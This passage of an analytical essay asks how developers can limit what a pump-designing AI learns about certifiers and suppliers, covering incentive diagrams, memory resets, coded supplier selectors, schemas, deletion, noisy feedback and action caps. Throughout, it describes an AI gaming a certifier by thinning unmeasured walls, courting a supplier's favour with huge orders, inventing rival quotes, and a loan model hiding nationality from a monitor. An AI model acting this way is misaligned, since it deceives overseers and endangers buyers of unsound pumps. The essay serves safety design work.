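Such training would remove the pump designer's reward for doing supplier A a favour in order to ask for one in return next spring. It would also remove the system's reason to place a trial order with supplier C, but a human buyer who understood the value of trial orders could restore that reason by approving them.

A system doesn't need a long horizon to exploit either fact about the certifier. It can thin three walls of the current casing and get approval at once, or ignore a complaint on the day it arrives. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that their method does nothing to prevent cheating that takes a single step. The method can't be relied on in pricing either, because some pricing algorithms that gave the future no weight still ended up near monopoly prices.

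The method is also hard to combine with learning from results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened next: a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and they scored that decision. The model went back to smuggling nationality. To keep the protection, a buyer would have to grade an order to A when the system places it, before anyone knows whether the castings will be late. The buyer could still consult past delivery records.

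Developers can check this rule by reading the training objective, but that shows only what training rewards. A system could still make long-range plans without ever having been rewarded for it, for instance because it had learned to imitate people who make them.

### Using a fact without wanting to change it

A purchasing manager who knows that supplier A favours its largest customer can plan around that preference or try to become the largest customer. The rule about influence would let an AI do the planning but remove its reason to try to become the largest customer. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory behind this rule, which uses causal influence diagrams and is the most exact of the six.

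Such a diagram has three kinds of node. One stands for the agent's decision, one for its utility (what its training or programming makes it maximise), and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent can see that thing before it decides. For a single order of castings, the diagram is:

*A's priorities* → *A's past deliveries* → *order*

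*A's priorities* → *delivery date*

*order* → *delivery date* → *profit*

"A's priorities" means whose orders A fills first. The order is the decision and profit is the utility.

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would respond to it. The diagram permits one if a path still leads from the variable to the decision after removing every arrow into the decision that carries no useful information. Such a path leads from A's priorities, through its past deliveries, to the order, so the system has a reason to respond to A's priorities even though it never observes them.

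An instrumental control incentive exists where the agent can raise its utility by way of some particular thing. Everitt and colleagues define it by a hypothetical. Let *X* change as it would under some decision *d*, hold the agent's own decision at its best choice, and compare the expected utilities:

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

If the two differ for every best policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over *X*. The researchers proved that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. In the diagram above, such a path runs through the delivery date, which is desirable because the manufacturer wants the system to get castings on time. No such path runs through A's priorities, because no arrow leads to them from the order. The system therefore has no reason to change A's priorities, although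 it does have a reason to use them.

Now extend the diagram to a year. A single huge order would make the manufacturer A's largest customer, which adds another path:

*order* → *A's later priorities* → *later delivery dates* → *later profit*

An incentive to control the supplier appears here. Suppose storing the surplus castings would cost $3,000, and being A's favourite customer would raise the on-time rate of the next 12 orders from 90% to 99%. If each late delivery costs $5,000, this would save 12 × 0.09 × $5,000 = $5,400, so the huge order would be worth a net $2,400 to the manufacturer. The system could discover this by trial and error, without writing to anyone at A.

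Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to remove such an incentive while leaving the others alone. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one would want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their agent values each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

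value of *a* = E[*U* given *a*, with *Z* as it would be under *ā*]

where *Z* is the delicate part and *ā* is the default. If A's priorities are delicate and the default is a normal order, the system gives the huge order no credit for the $5,400. It sees only the $3,000 for storage and places a normal order.

The three researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent would push the person into a river to get past. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. Similarly, if A's largest customer went bankrupt, the pump designer would take advantage of the better deliveries, but it wouldn't try to cause the bankruptcy.

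A system can influence something even when it has no incentive to do so. If it orders from A because A is punctual, the extra work may change how A treats its other customers. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) treats such predictable side effects as a separate category. The 2022 method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In a simulation of a service that recommends articles, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

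Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised a more troubling objection in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*. They imagine a game company that matches new players against opponents with expensive weapons so that the losers will buy the same weapons. Its designers set the matching algorithm to predict purchases as if players' opinions of the weapons had not changed. But a player who loses to someone with a mace also learns how to use a mace, and skill and opinion always change together in the algorithm's data. The algorithm can therefore attribute the purchases to skill and keep choosing the same opponents.

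The same thing could happen with A, because a huge order would also give its workers practice with the manufacturer's castings. If the system credited the better deliveries to practice, the order would still look worth $2,400. In a reply to the post, a member of Everitt's team agreed that a system may still influence something it has no control incentive over, and said the team had added the word "instrumental" to make this clear. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious than a side effect, because the agent can end up behaving as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

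The rule also forbids some ordinary business. Paying A's advertised fee for priority handling raises profit by changing which order A fills first, just as a gift to its foreman might. Developers would have to specify that the fee is acceptable and the gift is not. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this kind of choice a complicated ethical decision and warn that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into nodes. Over more than one step, experiments can't measure the required effects without further assumptions, so developers would probably need a simulator of A.

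For the certifier, the rule fails in a simpler way:

*wall the certifier measures* → *verdict* → *profit*

*design* → *verdict*

The design does not affect which wall the certifier chooses. The system has no reason to change the certifier's habits, including its neglect of complaints, because they already work in the system's favour. The system can exploit a weak check without influencing the institution, so a rule about influence will not prevent it.

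Another example from Everitt and colleagues suggests a possible fix. A university wants to predict applicants' grades without treating them differently by race. Its model isn't given an applicant's race but is given their high school, which in this example depends partly on race and affects grades. The model therefore has a response incentive on race, which the university can remove by withholding the school. Developers might similarly forbid only control incentives for suppliers, but could also forbid response incentives for the certifier's methods. Like the university, they would lose useful information, because the system can learn both which wall the certifier measures and how thick a wall should be from the same log of verdicts.

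### Leaving out whoever checks the work

Treating the certifier more strictly than the suppliers applies the rule about targets, which is the only rule in the table that sorts all four facts as intended. The rule follows from the argument for independent audits, because a supplier's habits are useful to the system but are not evidence about the system's designs.

As stated, however, the rule forbids the system from learning that the certifier requires 12-millimetre walls, even though knowing this leads to better pumps. A narrower version would let the system learn what the certifier requires but not how the certifier checks designs. The system learns both from verdicts alone, so developers could not apply this version just by choosing which documents to filter.

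It is also hard to say who counts as checking the system. A foundry that phones to ask whether a four-millimetre wall is a mistake is checking a design, and so is a hospital that returns a noisy pump. If the rule covers them all, it becomes almost as strict as the ban on learning about organisations. If it covers only the certifier, the system may learn which foundries cast whatever they receive without asking, and send its riskier designs there. It also does not prevent the system from mistreating suppliers, for example by inventing quotes from their rivals, as some simulated shopkeepers did. The system can still learn the certifier's habits from records about other organisations, for example by using warranty claims to work out how often the certifier recalculates.

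This rule is easier to test because it covers only a short list of facts about a few organisations. Developers can write down the list and test for each fact with simulated certifiers, which would be hopeless for a rule covering everything about people.

### Counting bits

Capping how much information a system keeps avoids arguments about what a fact means. The cap is blunter than Drexler's knowledge metering, which controls which facts a system receives.

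The dangerous facts are difficult to exclude by limiting memory because they are small. The delivery tally has six counts of five bits each, enough for numbers up to 31, so it takes 30 bits. Recording which of four walls the certifier measures takes two bits, and recording whether it follows up complaints takes one. Any memory large enough for the tally could hold both facts about the certifier, and a three-bit memory could hold both but not the tally. The fact about A's largest customer may also take only one bit, if the system already has a place to record it.

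A cap prevents a system from collecting knowledge in bulk, since rating the leniency of a thousand inspectors at five bits each would take 5,000 bits. But a general language model told only that a certifier is careless could draw on everything it has read about careless certifiers.

A cap on stored notes is easy to check, because anyone can measure the size of a notes file. Measuring how many bits a year of verdicts had added to a model's weights would be much harder. A system might also keep information outside its official memory, for example in the reference numbers of orders it will see again.

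### What a system knows and what it does

The danger may lie in what a system does with its knowledge rather than in the knowledge itself. Engineers often know which checks their certifier skips, and most of them still make all four walls thick enough. If so, developers are looking for the line in the wrong place, and the rules about horizon and influence are already attempts to regulate how a system uses what it knows.

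According to *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, Drexler now holds that broad knowledge of the world is compatible with a strong and safe focus on one task. His example is machine translation, which his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes as a safe and potentially superintelligent service. A translation system has to know what a bribe is to translate a letter that offers one, but it never offers one itself. This argument fits a translator better than a pump designer, because people can check a translation against the original. A pump designer places orders, and people can't tell from a huge order to supplier A whether the system expects a busy year or is trying to become A's largest customer.

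The main reply to this view is that uses are harder to verify than contents, because they depend on why the system acted. Asking the system is not a dependable way to find out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and concludes that this is impossible. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has an agent draw a diagram of its decision before acting and revise it as it goes, and presents this as open to outside verification. An inspector could check the diagram, but the agent might leave out something that influenced its choice.

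Experiments provide better evidence than explanations. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places agents in simulated workplaces where they can find a tempting shortcut in logs and notes. In one pair of conditions, the agents are allowed to take the shortcut, but it helps in only one of the two. If they take it more often when it helps, its usefulness must be affecting their behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes describing the incentives in a given diagram from measuring whether they change what an agent does. Swapping nationalities in the loan experiment was the same kind of test, and it exposed a use of nationality that the monitor reading the summaries had missed.

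When a system stores what it has learned as numbers in a table, developers can verify what it knows more easily than how it will use that knowledge. This advantage largely disappears when the knowledge is in a model's weights, because developers then have to infer both from tests. Removing a fact still gives a stronger guarantee than any test of use, because a system that really lacks the fact can't use it in any situation, while one that behaves well in a hundred tests may still misuse it in a situation the testers didn't try.

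In the definition of a response incentive, a policy responds to something if changing it would change the decision. Developers could test the pump designer on this basis by giving it the same pump to design four times, each time with a history of verdicts from a different simulated certifier. The certifiers would all apply the same standard, but each would measure a different wall. If every design had walls of equal thickness, the system would not be using the certifiers' methods. If each design was thickest where its own certifier measured, the system would be using them, whether it had set out to cheat or had honestly concluded that the other walls didn't matter. The test would not detect responses to habits that the developers had not thought to vary, such as how carefully a certifier works in its busiest month.

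## Can a long-running system use feedback while its knowledge of institutions stays limited?

Once developers have chosen a rule about what a pump-designing AI may learn, they have to build a system that follows it. They could wipe the system's memory after every task, move the delivery records into a separate program, restrict what its notes may contain, make its feedback less precise, or leave its knowledge alone and restrict what it can do. Each option lets some institutional knowledge through and has drawbacks for the manufacturer.

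### Starting every job afresh

Under checkpoint/restart, the pump designer starts each job without anything it noticed about the certifier during the last one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that this is often good engineering practice anyway, because a system that never changes behaves consistently and is easier to debug. Checkpoint/restart also works on systems that nobody can interpret. Drexler argues that developers can separate performing a task from learning across tasks without knowing how the system represents anything, because digital systems have distinct physical memory.

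Most current agents already work roughly like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It describes the usual language-model agent as one that takes a task, acts and resets, which lets its designers argue for its safety one task at a time. That argument fails once old records can influence new actions.

A reset blocks any inference that needs more evidence than one job provides, such as a comparison of two inspectors over hundreds of decisions. The system can still make inferences within a job. Suppose a job lasts until the certifier approves the pump, the system may resubmit any number of times, and the certifier always measures the same one of four walls. The system submits a casing with two thin walls. If the certifier passes it, the system has already got an unsound design approved. If the certifier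 rejects it, the measured wall is one of those two, and the system can find out which by submitting a second casing with only one of them thin. To prevent this, the developers could require an engineer's signature for every resubmission.

The effect of limiting memory to one task also depends on how broadly the task is defined. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that operate computers and take notes on facts, failed approaches and precautions, and a memory service that keeps those notes within one authorised task and session. This limit is tight if the task is to design one pump, but if the task is to run the pump line for a year, the notes are effectively persistent memory.

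The main drawback of a reset is losing the delivery tally, which was worth about $650 an order in the earlier example. A reset can also cause accidents, because it erases the system's memory of an order without cancelling the order. Ding and colleagues describe agents that, after a restart, resend earlier requests in slightly different form and so repeat irreversible actions. A pump designer could buy the same castings twice. To prevent this, the manufacturer would need to keep a list of open orders outside the system's memory that the system can consult, without recording who delivered late.

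### Does "this design passed" belong in the catalogue?

Drexler's looser scheme lets a system build up a catalogue of designs. In his sketch of an engineering system, a component called the curator stores designs that are new and score well on physical criteria. It stores them in a compact standard form, such as a shape and a dozen dimensions for a casing, which leaves little room for remarks about who approved what. Later jobs can start from the stored designs, so the catalogue works like a growing set of if-then rules for engineering.

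Drexler's criteria are physical, and the system can calculate them itself. But whether a design passes certification also depends on what the certifier chose to check. If the curator marked each design as passed or rejected, the catalogue would record wall thicknesses alongside verdicts, and a later job could use it to infer which wall the certifier measures.

Leaving out the mark but storing only approved designs has almost the same effect. Suppose each wall of a submitted casing is thick half the time. Every stored casing will have a thick outlet wall, while each of the other three walls will be thick in about half of them. The chance that at least one of those three is thick in all of the first ten stored designs is about 0.3%, so the pattern shows which wall is measured even though the catalogue contains no verdicts.

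So the certifier's verdict should stay out of the catalogue, and the curator should admit designs based on the stress calculation alone. The manufacturer still has to know which pumps it may sell, but the sales department can keep that list where the design system can't read it. If a rejection reveals a real requirement, such as a minimum thickness of 12 millimetres for all walls, an engineer can add it to the specification.

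This takes some of the engineer's time, and the system will keep proposing a kind of casing that the certifier rejects until somebody notices. It also relies on the engineer to write down the standard. An engineer who studied the rejections and wrote "outlet wall at least 12 millimetres" would have put the test into the specification by hand.

### A separate program for choosing suppliers

The pump designer can benefit from the delivery tally without seeing it. A separate program, the selector, could hold the six counts under coded names such as S1 and S2. The designer would send the selector a drawing, a quantity and a date. The selector would choose a foundry and return only a part number and a delivery date. A barcode scanner at the loading dock would update the counts.

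This relies on the principle, from Drexler's 2019 report, that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages. The designer can't favour a foundry because it doesn't know which one made a casting, and the selector, which knows how often S1 is late, can't write to anyone. Drexler also expects that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource, under pressure to save computing power, will not develop the same ability itself. The designer would then have little reason to learn how to choose foundries.

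Coded names are most useful if the designer is a general language model, which might associate a real foundry's name with what people have written about it. They are less useful if something else identifies the supplier. If A quotes five weeks, B six and C eight, the delivery date identifies the foundry. An inspection report might also identify it, if one foundry's castings tend to have the same small gas holes. The developers could round all dates to the month, though this would make scheduling less precise. They could also combine the selector with checkpoint/restart, so that the designer never gets data on enough castings to learn a pattern.

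Limiting the system's knowledge does more harm when a delay has a cause that somebody could have explained. Suppose a strike closes A's port on 1 January, and everyone expects it to end on 1 March. Castings take six weeks to arrive, so anything ordered from A on or after 18 January should arrive once the strike is over. A buyer who follows the news would start ordering from A again on that day.

The selector's only information is about the late deliveries. If ten of A's castings have missed their dates by 18 January, A's record has gone from 18 on time and 2 late to 18 on time and 12 late, and its estimated on-time rate has fallen from 0.86 to 0.59, below C's 0.75. A selector that always took the best estimate would now order from C. If the true on-time rates in normal conditions are 90% for A and 75% for C, each of these orders costs an average of $750 more in delays than an order from A.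 At five orders a week, the manufacturer loses $22,500 by 1 March.

The losses continue after the strike. A's estimate would need at least 34 more orders at its usual rate to return above 0.75, but this selector no longer sends A any orders. Random trial orders and discounting old results would help the selector recover, but more slowly than a buyer who knew the date would.

The buyer can solve this without teaching the selector anything about strikes. She tells it to place no orders with S1 before 18 January and to ignore S1's deliveries due in January and February, which restores S1's record to 18 and 2. The selector receives only a code and a few dates. Giving these instructions takes her a few minutes, provided that someone's job includes following the news.

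### Forms instead of free text

A supplier code and a few dates are easy to check. A note such as "S1 struggles when its port closes, but the manager finds a way round if we ask early" would be much harder to check, partly because it can hold more information. A note of 200 characters, using only lowercase letters and spaces, can carry up to 200 × log₂ 27 ≈ 950 bits, while the whole delivery tally takes 30. The greater difficulty is that a reviewer can miss what a sentence implies, whereas a number in a labelled column has one plain meaning. The model that conveyed loan applicants' nationality through its tone did so while being monitored.

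Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) also prefer forms in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, though for reliability rather than safety. They work for xmemory, a company that develops such memory systems. They argue that text mixes facts with explanations, hypotheticals and tone, so a system has to interpret it afresh at every reading. They propose using a schema, a fixed list of fields that defines what the system must record, what it may ignore and which values it must never guess. A schema can also limit a system's knowledge. If the form has fields only for the supplier code, the due date and the arrival date, a system can't use it to record that A's foreman favours a larger customer.

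The protection depends on which fields the developers choose. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) describes memory systems that sort their input into typed relations such as "lives in" and "works at". A purchasing form with fields for "works at" and "approves" would in effect collect an organisation chart.

Something also has to fill in the form. A scanner can do this for deliveries, but a certifier's letter has to be read. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that schemas move the burden to the writing step. Their system, which splits the work into stages and checks each one, reached 90.4% accuracy on individual objects in an extraction test but only 62.7% on whole outputs. Whatever reads the certifier's letters also takes in information the form leaves out, so it should be a separate component that keeps nothing from one letter to the next.

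Fixed forms can hinder the work itself. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) points out that later observations may change how earlier information should be grouped, and that a predefined schema limits this regrouping. The agents in that study instead write linked documents and reorganise them as they learn. This would help a manufacturer whose two foundries had merged, but it would also allow a page about the certifier to grow every month.

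With current models, the manufacturer may not lose much by keeping only records. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents often benefit from individual past episodes but do not reliably turn them into stable general lessons. This fits the earlier finding that stored rules made agents do worse than records alone. However, the paper argues that raw records won't work in the long term because they pile up without limit. A delivery tally avoids this problem, unlike full correspondence, because a tally of a thousand orders takes up hardly more space than a tally of forty.

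### Expiry, review and deletion

Developers could also make stored information expire. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a long-running agent whose confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days:

*c*ₜ = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/30)

After 90 days, a fact has an eighth of its original weight. But the agent deletes nothing in normal operation, so that its operator can reconstruct any past decision. Ding and colleagues warn that the right query can still retrieve a faded record, so fading isn't deletion. Brady's trial ran for 23 days, less than the 30-day half-life, so it can't show how well the fading works over time.

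Real deletion works better, but a program can still learn small facts from the records that remain. Suppose a site submits 20 designs a year, each wall has a one-in-ten chance of being thin, and the certifier rejects a casing whenever the one wall it measures is thin. A program that knew only one wall mattered could identify it from a full year of verdicts about 95% of the time. If the log kept only the last three months, or five verdicts, the program could still identify the wall 39% of the time. If a thousand such sites shared a certifier and a log, three months would provide 5,000 verdicts, and deleting older ones would make no difference.

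Letting old delivery results expire loses little useful information. At five orders a week, a three-month log still holds about 65 results, and older ones are often misleading. Warranty work needs a longer record of which foundry made each casting, but the manufacturer can keep that in an archive the AI can't search.

Reviewers can catch some of what expiry misses. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes a store in which every memory must link to the episode or document it came from and may have limits on where and for how long it applies. The system flags poorly supported memories for review and can withhold them in the meantime. For the pump designer, this would stop an unsupported theory about the certifier but let through a well-supported one, which is more dangerous, unless the reviewer also had a list of forbidden subjects.

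Even when a reviewer finds a forbidden note, deleting it may not remove the knowledge. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench* with invented secret codes. They put a code in an agent's memory, had the memory system build a summary, and then deleted the original record. A single direct question still recovered the code about two-thirds of the time. It never did when they repeated the procedure with a memory that had never contained the code.

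The summary in that test copied the records, so the code was still readable. A separate test is more informative because the researchers left no complete copy of the code, only its three parts in separate records and a public rule for joining them. Three small language models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary that had drawn on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero, but this worked because the benchmark kept a perfect list of those summaries. Codes are also easier to trace than ideas, because a filter can search for a code, while an idea such as "reviewer J likes cast casings" can be phrased in many ways.

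None of this helps if the system has also trained on its notes. Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can delete a fact from a model's weights as they would a row from a database. Some of the systems they survey put new learning into small add-on modules and leave the main model unchanged. Developers can then remove a whole module, but not one fact inside it. Without such modules, they have to go back to weights saved before the training and lose everything useful the system has learned since. It would be simpler not to train the pump designer on institutional feedback at all.

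### Blurring the feedback

The manufacturer could instead give the system less precise feedback by reporting only totals, such as "four of last quarter's five designs passed". Totals would make it harder for the system to match verdicts to wall thicknesses, but they also wouldn't identify the failed design, so an engineer would have to correct it.

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical method for adding noise to data. It dates from 2006, and statisticians use it to publish facts about a population without revealing much about any one person. Suppose a procedure *M* uses some randomness to turn a set of records into a report. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in a single entry, and for any set *S* of possible reports,

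P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A small ε means strong protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one verdict can make a given report at most about 1.1 times as likely, so the report reveals very little about that verdict.

The protection weakens as reports accumulate, because in the worst case their values of ε add up. A year of weekly reports from the same records, each with an ε of 0.1, has a total ε of 5.2, which raises the factor from 1.1 to e^5.2, or about 181. A system that runs for years would have to receive noisier and noisier reports, or eventually none.

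Even with few reports, differential privacy hides individual records but preserves general patterns, including the institutional habits that the system is not supposed to learn. Suppose that in a year one inspector passes 8,000 of 10,000 designs and another passes 7,000. The standard method adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, which here is about 10, so the published totals might be 8,007 and 6,988. These totals would not reveal whether a particular design had passed, but they would still show which inspector was more lenient.

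Noise on individual results has the same weakness. Flipping each result with probability 1/4 gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. The table uses the earlier formula for comparing two rates, with true on-time rates of 90% for A and 60% for B.

| What the system learns | Exact results | One in four flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two inspectors is more lenient | 290 decisions each | about 1,470 each |
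| The same, with a thousand sites pooled | 11 days | about 8 weeks |
| Whether A or B is more punctual | 29 orders each | about 160 each |

The noise means that learning takes about five times as much evidence, whether the knowledge is dangerous or useful. A large network of sites can easily provide the extra evidence, but a single manufacturer choosing a foundry would struggle to.

The definition can also protect a whole institution if the developers treat everything it has done as one entry. The noise must then be large enough to hide thousands of verdicts, and with them the certifier's habits. But the same treatment would hide A's on-time rate, which a buyer needs to know, and the system could learn only how punctual foundries are in general. Differential privacy is better suited to protecting confidential details within single records, such as the terms of one customer's order.

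### Limiting what the system can do

Drexler thinks broad knowledge is harmless in a translation program, but he warned in 2019 that similar understanding applied to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks. An AI that designs pumps and places orders is between the two, and its developers can make it more like the translation program by limiting what it can do.

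They might let it order only through a form that caps quantity and monthly spending and has no free-text box. An agent can't invent a rival's quote or propose a cartel through such a form. The quantity cap would also stop it from placing one huge order to become A's largest customer. In Brady's system, the agent can send email only to a fixed list of recipients, and its own safety evaluation can't override the list. An inspector can verify rules like these by reading them, without knowing anything about the model's contents. Such rules also work on today's general language models, which already know a great deal about institutions.

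However, submitting designs is part of the pump designer's job, so a limit on its actions will not stop it from submitting a casing with one thick wall and three thin ones. Only a check on the casing itself will, such as a separate stress program that every design must pass first. Ding and colleagues similarly point out that permissions don't help if a bad memory leads an agent to choose an authorised but wrong action. Small permitted actions can also add up, so twelve orders just under the cap might win A's favour as surely as one huge order.

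The manufacturer also gives up automated bargaining, which helped some of the best agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine tests buy cheaply. A human buyer would instead have to agree prices with each foundry in advance and handle exceptions.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz, proposes limiting both a system's effects and its capabilities. It considers how far the effects can spread and whether people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the system's field. In one example, an AI laboratory assistant designs drug experiments, and a trusted person or a non-AI program must assess each one before it runs. Mateusz also requires the assistant to lack a good model of human psychology and social dynamics, arguing that outside controls work only on a model that isn't capable enough to get round them. By the same reasoning, a spending cap is more secure if the pump designer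 doesn't know who can raise it.

### When ignorant components add up

Several of these designs divide the work among components that each know little. Drexler recommended such combinations but warned of their main weakness, which is that people could combine safe specialists into a system whose abilities were "effectively unconstrained". Brains, engineering teams and market economies all get broad abilities from narrow parts in this way.

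The pump business could do this by accident. Suppose again that reviewer J favours cast casings and reviewer K favours welded ones. One component designs casings and labels each job 0 for cast or 1 for welded. Another schedules submissions, and can send each job to desk 1, where J works, or desk 2, where K works. The scheduler has no information about what a casing or a reviewer is. If its developers reward it for approvals, it can learn from about 70 verdicts to send jobs labelled 0 to desk 1 and jobs labelled 1 to desk 2. The pass rate rises from 70% to 90%, although the pumps are no better.

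No component understands the institution, yet the scheduler's routing table now contains the reviewers' preferences, encoded as a rule about zeros and ones. Removing the job label from the scheduler's input would bring the pass rate back to 70% with no downside, but someone has to realise that the label matters. Ten components have 45 possible connections between them, and each may carry several such labels.

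Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can easily prevent AI systems from colluding to deceive people, by using many different systems that have no memory of earlier rounds and see only what their own task requires. Most of that advice would help here too, although the designer and the scheduler aren't colluding. Training on approvals is enough to fit one to the other without a shared plan. Drexler accepted that some combinations of stable components might behave in unexpected and harmful ways, but he thought developers could learn to recognise and avoid these combinations, and that this would be more manageable than confining a single self-modifying agent.

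Mateusz likewise distinguishes a model's capabilities from those of the larger system around it, which may be wider or narrower. Developers who use simulated certifiers to test for institutional knowledge should therefore test the whole system. A designer that makes all four walls equally thick when tested alone may produce lopsided casings once connected to the catalogue, the scheduler and the program that reads the certifier's letters.
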